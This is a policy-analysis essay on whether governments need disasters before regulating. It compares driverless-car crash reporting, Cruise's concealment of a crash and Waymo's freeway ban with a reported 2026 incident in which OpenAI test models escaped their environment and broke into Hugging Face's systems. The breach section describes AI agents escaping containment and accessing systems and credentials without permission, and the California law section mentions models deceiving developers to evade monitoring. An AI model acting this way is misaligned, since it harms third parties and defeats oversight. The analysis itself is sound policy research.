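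Near misses can lead to change without public pressure. In 1986 the FAA published its first chart of helicopter routes around Washington because the NTSB had recommended one after a Boeing 727 and a helicopter nearly collided on take-off, with no injuries. The chart cost little and did not reduce traffic, whereas moving Route 4 would have inconvenienced the military and other operators. An AI company might readily add a confirmation step after a near miss but resist a limit on what its agents may do unsupervised. For changes that companies resist, a law could require the regulator to respond publicly once the number of serious near misses passed a set level, even if no one had died.

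## Driverless cars: mandatory crash reports and the cost of concealment

Unlike pilots, who choose whether to report a close call to NASA, companies that run driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. The government publishes most of what they send. A driverless car resembles an AI agent, but it works on public roads, where researchers can measure how often it fails. One operator, Cruise, shut down its driverless taxi service after withholding information about the worst part of a crash. Another, Waymo, has a far better safety record, yet California barred its cars from freeways over incidents that injured nobody.

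### What companies have to report

On June 29, 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent 108 companies its Standing General Order on crash reporting, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake at the same time but require a human driver to stay fully engaged.

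NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company must report one if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
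| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company can't delay the report by investigating further, because the deadline applies even if it hasn't checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost it up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

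Companies can ask NHTSA to keep only three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders can count crashes without this information, but they would need it to work out why a car failed.

The original order gave companies 24 hours to report serious crashes. The 2025 amendment extended this to five days and let companies leave out most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car. NHTSA said the changes would keep the safety benefits while "reducing unnecessary burdens". A fall in reports since the amendment took effect in June 2025 could therefore partly reflect the new rules. The amendment was also part of a wider federal effort to promote driverless cars. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes a plan, announced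 on the same day as the amendment, to exempt more of them from vehicle standards. The amendment is thus weak evidence that regulators relaxed the rules because crashes had become rarer.

### Whether the order needed a disaster

NHTSA says it issued the 2021 order because timely crash notifications had been limited and varied by manufacturer. The agency's acting head, Steven Cliff, also hoped the data would build public confidence in federal oversight, according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*.

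Fatal crashes had already drawn attention to the technology. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and several people had died in Teslas using driver assistance. These deaths probably made the order easier to justify. But the order came more than three years after Herzberg's death and doesn't look like a response to any single disaster.

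NHTSA could act without a disaster because vehicle safety law already allowed it to demand reports from manufacturers. It did not need new legislation from Congress, where the oil spill and aviation bills stalled for months. An agency with the same power over AI agents could start collecting reports in a year without a disaster, but a legislature would first have to grant that power.

### What Cruise left out

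On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Cruise, the robotaxi could not have avoided hitting her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured.

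A human driver had caused the first collision, so Cruise had a good defence for everything except the dragging. In meetings over the following days, it intended to show regulators the full video, but connection problems sometimes interfered. Its staff never said that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", Fortune (2024) reported. They also showed journalists an incomplete video because the company was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver.

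California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had played only part of the video and had not disclosed that the car moved again after the impact. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, according to Luu's summary of the later investigation. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned (OPB, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024).

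Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the company had not meant to deceive regulators. It blamed technical problems, poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

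The penalties came over the following year. California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, could have fined Cruise $1.5 million, and Fortune reported that the company offered $75,000. The two settled for $112,500. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise had left the dragging out of its reports under the Standing General Order. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over the false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

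### The crash and the concealment

Those three penalties, all for what Cruise told regulators or failed to tell them, total about $2.1 million. According to press reports, Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, so its direct payments for the crash were several times those for the concealment. Both amounts are tiny compared with what GM had invested.

The expensive consequence for Cruise was losing its service, and here the effect of the concealment is harder to separate from the effect of the safety problems. The DMV suspended Cruise on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Even if Cruise had been fully candid, it might have had to take its cars off the road until it fixed the software.

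There is some evidence that regulators would have responded more mildly if Cruise had been candid about the October 2023 crash. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and the rest kept running. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), but Waymo's service continued. Neither crash is closely comparable to the one in October 2023, because dragging an injured person is a more alarming failure.

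Concealment also made the suspension harder to end. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software, but it also had to persuade regulators to believe its next account of a crash. It never resumed driverless rides for the public. GM attributed the closure to the cost of expanding and to growing competition, so concealment was not the only reason. But Cruise was less able to deal with either problem while its cars were off the road and its main competitor was expanding.

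The case is therefore good evidence that concealment can be ruinous when regulators discover it. It is much weaker evidence about whether concealment benefits companies on average, because successfully hidden failures would not appear in the record.

### Waymo's safety record

Alphabet's Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

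Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates amount to about 180 crashes for its cars and about 1,020 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the totals are about 3 and 58.

Waymo takes its crashes from the reports it has to file under the Standing General Order and identifies each one, so other researchers can check the count. The crash rate for human drivers involves more judgment, because Waymo raises it to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower rather than 82% lower.

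An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also favours Waymo. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports.

The results differ more by city. The institute found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. Both studies find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they cover different mileage and seem to count different kinds of crash, which may explain some of the gap.

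These comparisons depend on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. A reporting law for AI agents that copied the order would not require companies to report how many tasks their agents perform.

Another limit of Waymo's figures is that the human benchmark excludes freeways, which matters for what happened in California. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways.

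### A ban without a collision

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July.

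The problem also came back. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Another driver's video of this became popular on social media, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

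On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing their repeated entry into zones where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, but still had no final fix by the end of November.

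Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A second recall, filed the same day, came after a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

The Standing General Order did not require Waymo to report the closed-lane incidents, because it covers only physical impacts. NHTSA can still investigate other dangerous behaviour. In November it began examining whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

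Governments don't always wait for a large disaster. California's DMV acted on near misses two days after three cars entered the same construction closure near Burlingame. But the FAA left helicopter Route 4 in place for almost twelve years after controllers asked to move it. The DMV's decision was easier because it could restrict a permit without a vote in the legislature, and the restriction mainly affected one company and its passengers, not the military.

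### Did a good record make each lapse count for more?

Waymo's low crash rate did not end scrutiny of the company. In 2026 its cars were subject to several recalls, federal investigations and a state ban, even though the company could cite hundreds of avoided injury crashes.

It is harder to show that the lapses drew more attention because they were rare. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that people expect the technology to work perfectly. He thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they expand. If he is right, the public may judge a Waymo that drives in a closed lane more harshly than a person who does the same.

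In its explanation, the DMV emphasized that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after it had restricted the company over the May incidents and the company had made changes. Eleven entries in 40 days is a small number for a service that provides about half a million rides a week, roughly one per 260,000 rides. The rate on freeways was higher, because only some of those rides used them. There was also a new incident every three or four days, which is often if road workers are standing in the lane.

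Shared software gives regulators another reason to react strongly to a few lapses. If three Waymos drive into a closed lane, they probably share a fault that thousands of other cars may also have, whereas three human drivers would each have made a separate mistake. The same is true of AI agents that run on one model, so a regulator would be right to take one agent's failure more seriously than a similar mistake by an employee.

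Waymo's good safety record may also have kept the ban narrow. The DMV let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where most of its safety evidence comes from, whereas in 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permit. But Cruise had also withheld information, and Waymo's known problem was specific to freeways, so the DMV might have chosen a narrow ban even if Waymo's record had been worse. On balance, the evidence suggests that regulators kept watching as crashes became rarer and reacted to repeated lapses, but it does not show that rarity itself made them stricter.

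### Why software agents are easier to overlook

A car crash often has witnesses, and it leaves damage at a particular place, where police and insurers can inspect it. Local officials know which roads are affected and can close them to a company's cars. When an AI agent sends private files to the wrong person or breaks into a server, the damage may be in another country.

A crash is also easy to define, since "physical impact" leaves much less room for argument than a phrase such as "serious AI failure" would. The definition still missed the closed-lane incidents, and AI reporting laws have to specify which incidents count without an impact to look for.

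Waymo operates all of its cars, so it could keep the whole fleet off freeways while it worked on a fix. But many AI agents run on customers' computers, and some are open-source programs that their developers cannot switch off. A regulator that wanted to stop agents from doing one dangerous kind of task might have to deal with thousands of users instead of one company.

Cruise concealed part of a crash that happened in public. Its car injured a woman on a city street, emergency crews came to free her, and cameras recorded what happened, yet the DMV said the company had not told it that the car dragged her. If an AI agent caused damage inside its developer's systems, regulators would have far fewer ways to find out that the developer's account was incomplete.

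## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and the political response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to confine them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had directed them to. The damage was limited, but two days after OpenAI admitted its role, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill in response. The breach is therefore a good test of whether governments wait for a large disaster before acting on AI agents.

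### Hugging Face noticed first

The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by autonomous AI agents but did not link them to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. Its staff traced the attack to the company's own models on July 20, and OpenAI made this public on July 21.

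OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after discovering it, which compares well with Cruise's behaviour. But the discovery took a week, and there were earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of its teams saw models reach the internet without permission in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the testing.

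OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had requested the analysis and supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, which investigators of AI incidents seldom get. However, OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for the signs it missed in May and June, and for the days after July 13 when it still had not noticed the breach.

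Because a separate company had found the attack and announced it, OpenAI could have hidden its own role but not the incident itself.

### A partial fit with Birkland's definition

The breach seemed sudden to the public, but the problem had been developing inside OpenAI for about two months, which made the breach hard to attribute to chance. DeLeo and colleagues would expect this to limit the breach's influence. The missed signs may instead have increased its influence by giving politicians a company to blame. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless".

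The breach was also rare when it happened. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) calls it "unprecedented." Anthropic later warned that its models had also escaped from test environments. The first bills followed one striking event, and its novelty may have helped them. Senators who called for a vote in September cited several incidents, so repetition may have helped later.

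The harm was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials, but found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and data. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Birkland also counts events that reveal possible future harm as focusing events, and most of the alarm was about future harm. Forlini, for example, mentions the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital.

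Birkland's definition also requires that the harm fall, or be able to fall, on a definable area or community, and the breach fits this requirement poorly. An oil spill ruins a particular coast, and a plane crash leaves families who can lobby Congress together. The breach had one corporate victim, and a future attack could hit almost anyone whose computers are online. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group rather than a victim, sued OpenAI on September 29. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission, but did not ask for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

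The public and policymakers learned of the breach at almost the same time, first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. OpenAI had learned of its own role only about a day earlier.

The breach also differed from an everyday mishap because it happened during OpenAI's internal tests, which had weaker safeguards than its products. Someone who uses an agent to book flights had no reason to think the same thing could happen to them. There was little to photograph, and legislators who worried about the breach had to extrapolate from a small harm to a larger one.

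### What politicians did

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | "Kill switch" bill (Lieu and Moran) | Would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan and others) | Would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size |
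| August 24 | Proposed addition to the FRONTIER Act (Subramanyam) | Would add language on containing models |
| September 3 | Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Would create security standards for AI agents, voluntary for most organisations |
| September 15 | Call for a vote (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Their bill would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| September 29 | White House accord with six AI companies | Voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight |
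| September 30 | Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" | Collected testimony |
| By October 1 | Liability bill (Hawley and Murphy) | Would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law |
| November 19 | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Briefs members and promotes legislation |

Most of these steps had support from both parties. The main exception is the White House accord, which the administration agreed directly with companies.

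The kill switch bill was the quickest response, arriving days after the disclosure (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*), but it is poorly suited to what went wrong. A government can order a shutdown only if someone knows that a model is misbehaving, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until the worst was over. Better monitoring, or a duty to report the signs from May, would have been more likely to limit the damage. A shutdown power could still help in a longer emergency, or if a company refused to stop.

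Representative Suhas Subramanyam's proposal addressed the problem more directly. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language prompted by the breach. This is the clearest case of the breach changing a proposal's content as well as the attention it received.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to write standards for how organisations inventory their AI agents and keep tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to comply. Several security companies supported the bill, which is unsurprising because customers would probably need products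 like theirs to meet the standards. Such logs could also help ordinary users, for example by showing someone who loses a folder what the agent had done.

Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10 and chaired the hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined his invitation to appear. Hawley argued at the hearing that "if you break it, you pay for it", and he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, put a similar principle into their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes liability for hacking incidents in particular, which would not include a deleted photograph collection or a wrong purchase.

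President Trump instead signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In Basu's summary, its terms are that the companies press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the announcement, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

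The accord might improve safety if the companies keep to it, since audits and board oversight are real safeguards. It also lets opponents of legislation argue that the problem is already being handled. Carrigan's warning about symbolic responses after the Deepwater Horizon disaster applies to the accord, because outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has changed its internal controls.

### Proposals that were already waiting

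Several of the measures that gained attention after July were older than the breach. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025. The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day as the kill switch bill, but according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), its sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which two of them, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released in draft on June 4.

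Congress also had an incident reporting bill before the breach. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models to cover, and would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

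Under that bill, OpenAI would have had until July 27 to report the breach if the seven days had started when it recognised the agents as its own. It published its role on July 21, so the law would not have sped up that disclosure. Any benefit would have depended on the bill's thresholds, which nobody had yet written. If they had covered models reaching the internet without permission, the deadline could have fallen in early June, more than a month before the attack.

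The president had already signed an executive order on June 2 asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The September accord therefore looks more like a continuation of this voluntary approach than a change caused by the breach.

This pattern supports Kingdon's account, in which an event helps proposals that specialists have already prepared. Counting the bills introduced after July therefore exaggerates the effect of the breach, because some would have appeared anyway. Moran's bill shows that legislators were willing to propose mandatory reporting without a disaster. Proposing a bill takes little effort, though, and the breach may have mattered more by getting other legislators to take existing bills seriously.

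The older proposals also affect what a federal law would do. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. An alarming event could help pass a federal law that is weaker than the strict state rules some people wanted. This is a realistic possibility, because some legislatures used the attention after mass shootings to loosen gun laws.

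### The researcher who resigned

On September 8, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI for a total of three years, and wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) says lawmakers appeared to be responding to his concerns as well as to the breach.

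Coxon's resignation may have mattered more than the breach for one Senate bill. Anonymous sources who knew about the negotiations told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill motivated largely by the resignation, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The sources also described the bill as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections, and they may have had an interest in promoting it. Still, their account of the motive is worth taking seriously, because they named the resignation when an attack on a real company would have been a more persuasive reason for a new law.

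Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also dates a burst of activity to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. Their warnings revived the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, which had been pending since July. The breach alone had apparently not been enough to keep those bills moving.

Coxon's resignation had some features of a focusing event, though it was not a disaster. It was sudden, everyone could read about it at once, and it drew attention to possible future harm. Unlike the breach, it centred on a person, and someone who knows little about computing can understand a man giving up his job because he fears what his employer is building. Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event, which included symbols and personal experience, fits the resignation better than Birkland's stricter version.

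The two triggers are hard to separate, because each probably made the other more effective. Coxon's warning would have been easier to dismiss if AI models had not just attacked another company. News coverage of the breach, in turn, had begun to fade when he resigned. Tanker spills in 1990 may have similarly helped the oil bill by renewing the pressure that the Exxon Valdez had created.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced a campaign on September 9 for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices to ask for legislation. The breach may have convinced OpenAI that voluntary safeguards were not enough. The company may also have expected a national law to be less burdensome than many different state laws, although Lehane expressed support for some state legislation too. Whatever its reasons, politicians were hearing demands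 for rules from an AI company as well as from the industry's critics.

### What had become law by December

None of the federal bills in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the November 3 elections. When the new caucus formed on November 19, its leaders were still calling for basic guardrails.

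Regulation also faced determined opposition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill's supporters must win votes from the other party even if the majority's leaders agree to a vote.

The caucus had 26 founding members, about 6% of the House. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. A caucus cannot pass legislation, but it can keep some members interested in AI safety when nothing dramatic is happening. It could do some of the work that seismologists and engineers did between earthquakes, if specialists supply it with proposals.

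California did pass binding laws, though neither requires a kill switch. In early September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with a deadline of January 1, 2029.

The breach may have made it easier for Newsom to sign these laws, but legislators had introduced both bills more than a year earlier, in early 2025, so the laws are weak evidence that the breach produced binding rules. They do count against the claim that a government needs a catastrophe before acting, because no AI catastrophe had occurred when the legislature passed them.

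Four and a half months is too short to conclude that Congress will wait for a worse incident before legislating. Congress took about 17 months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill and nearly 18 after the Colgan crash. But four and a half months after the spill, the Senate had passed its version of the oil bill, while the AI bills had apparently not passed either chamber. The election recess explains part of the difference. Another part is that Congress had been debating oil liability since 1975, and opinion on AI regulation was less settled.

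Supporters also have little time left, because bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced, perhaps under different committee leaders and without the attention the issue drew the previous summer. Representative Ted Lieu has proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan committee on AI if their party takes control of the House, which would at least give the subject a permanent place there.

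The order of events fits what Jones, Sulkin and Larsen found about American institutions. Letters and bills came within days or weeks, a hearing was held after ten weeks, and no federal law had followed. In the threshold model, Congress seems to have a low threshold for discussing agents and a much higher one for regulating them. The breach was enough to cross the first threshold, even though nobody was hurt and the known losses were small.

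### How earlier predictions fared

Before 2026, many people who worried about advanced AI disagreed about whether a limited event would prompt governments to act. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", but this is premature because the label fits only if governments and companies act on the breach. The phrase also helps OpenAI by presenting the breach as a lesson for the whole world. OpenAI says that other developers' models will soon be as capable, which may well be true, but this draws attention away from the signs that its own staff missed.

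Leicht predicted that good safeguards could remove the small shocks that might warn people in time. The breach is a partial counterexample because it was a moderate shock. But it came from a model with reduced safeguards in an internal test, so Leicht could still be right about products that millions of people use. As those products become more dependable, most of the alarming incidents could happen in companies' own tests.

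Leicht's claim that near misses have very little political effect held up less well. The agents did break into Hugging Face and take data, so the breach was not quite a near miss, but legislators reacted mainly to what might have happened. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Possible harm was enough to produce bills and a hearing. Leicht was also pessimistic about whether such an event would change the politics enough for strict regulation to pass, and that pessimism has held up so far.

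Leicht also worried that people would learn too late that AI had caused a disaster, because a cyberattack involving AI might look like any other and attention could be gone by the time investigators worked out the cause. In July, however, Hugging Face attributed the attack to AI agents in its first announcement, OpenAI identified itself five days later, and the kill switch bill followed two days after that. This speed depended on a technically skilled victim and a developer that came forward. A hospital with a small IT department might have taken much longer to work out what had happened, and the developer of a freely available model might never have known.

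Leicht's warning that the first shock could lead to the wrong remedy deserves more weight. He compares such a remedy to France's Maginot Line, which was built to stop an earlier kind of attack. The kill switch bill shows how this could happen, because it addresses a model that people know to be dangerous, while OpenAI's main failure was not noticing the danger. Congress had other proposals, including audits and incident reports, so it has not committed to one remedy.

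Some AI safety campaigners predicted instead that an event serves as a warning only to people who already have a way of understanding it. Others are likely to be confused about its cause or to treat it as a normal accident. There is some support for this in the record. Moran, who had proposed incident reporting in June, sponsored the kill switch bill in July and became a co-chair of the caucus in November. Obernolte, Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal had also worked on AI bills before the breach. Trump and Johnson had access to the same news but saw no reason for strict regulation.

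The prediction is hard to test, though, because anyone who reacts to an event can afterwards be described as having been prepared for it. A fair test would record legislators' views before an event and check whose views changed. The breach may have mostly encouraged legislators who already wanted regulation. Seven Republicans joined a safety caucus, which is a small sign that the breach influenced some others too, but several of them could have held the same views in June.

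Another point made in discussions of warning shots is that an alarming event can increase enthusiasm for AI instead of producing a backlash. Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, so a reader could reasonably conclude that companies need more AI to defend themselves. The breach made AI agents look powerful as well as dangerous, and that apparent power gives some governments a reason to want them sooner. Senators at the September hearing were divided over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

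### Compared with the years before

Federal AI policy used to be different. In his 2023 article *Looking through a Policy Window with Tinted Glasses*, Daniel Schiff reviewed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. The documents paid little attention to focusing events or indicators that highlighted social and ethical harm, and more to economic and geopolitical concerns. They often mentioned ethics, but seldom turned it into specific policies.

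By autumn 2026, a particular incident had been the subject of a Senate hearing and a stated reason for several specific bills. Events had therefore become much more important in the federal debate. The comparison with earlier strategy documents from government agencies is rough, because such documents are more cautious than bills and senators' letters, and because AI had become far more capable.

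Lawmakers were still concerned about protecting innovation. Obernolte promised that his bill would protect people "without undermining American innovation", and the House caucus put innovation in its name. Schiff's finding that general concern often fails to become policy also still applied at the federal level, although lawmakers had now proposed specific rules but had not enacted them.

Even if agents became much more reliable for ordinary users, Congress would still have reasons to discuss them, as long as serious incidents in testing became public. But the bills that followed the breach deal mostly with hacking, shutdowns and catastrophic risk. They would do little to settle who refunds a wrong purchase or whether an agent must ask before it deletes someone's files. If everyday mishaps became too rare for users to complain about, a breach like this one would probably not put those questions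 back on the agenda.

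## Which failures the reporting laws capture

Congress was still debating incident reporting in December 2026, but California and the European Union already required it of the most advanced AI developers. Laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. These governments legislated without waiting for an AI disaster, but their definitions of a reportable incident mostly apply only after one has happened. In the three states, a developer usually doesn't have to report anything until someone is hurt or the damage is enormous.

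### California's four kinds of incident

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
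2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

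On the most natural reading, if an agent destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the damage alone would not oblige its developer to report it. Deaths don't always trigger a report either. If a criminal directed an agent to attack a hospital and ten patients died, nobody would have lost control of the model, and the death toll would be well short of 50.

Deception is the one failure that a developer may have to report before any harm occurs, so the legislature evidently considered warning signs. But the developer has to judge whether its own model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has an interest in deciding that it doesn't. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that openly ignores an instruction and deletes a database, because that agent has not deceived anyone.

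The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

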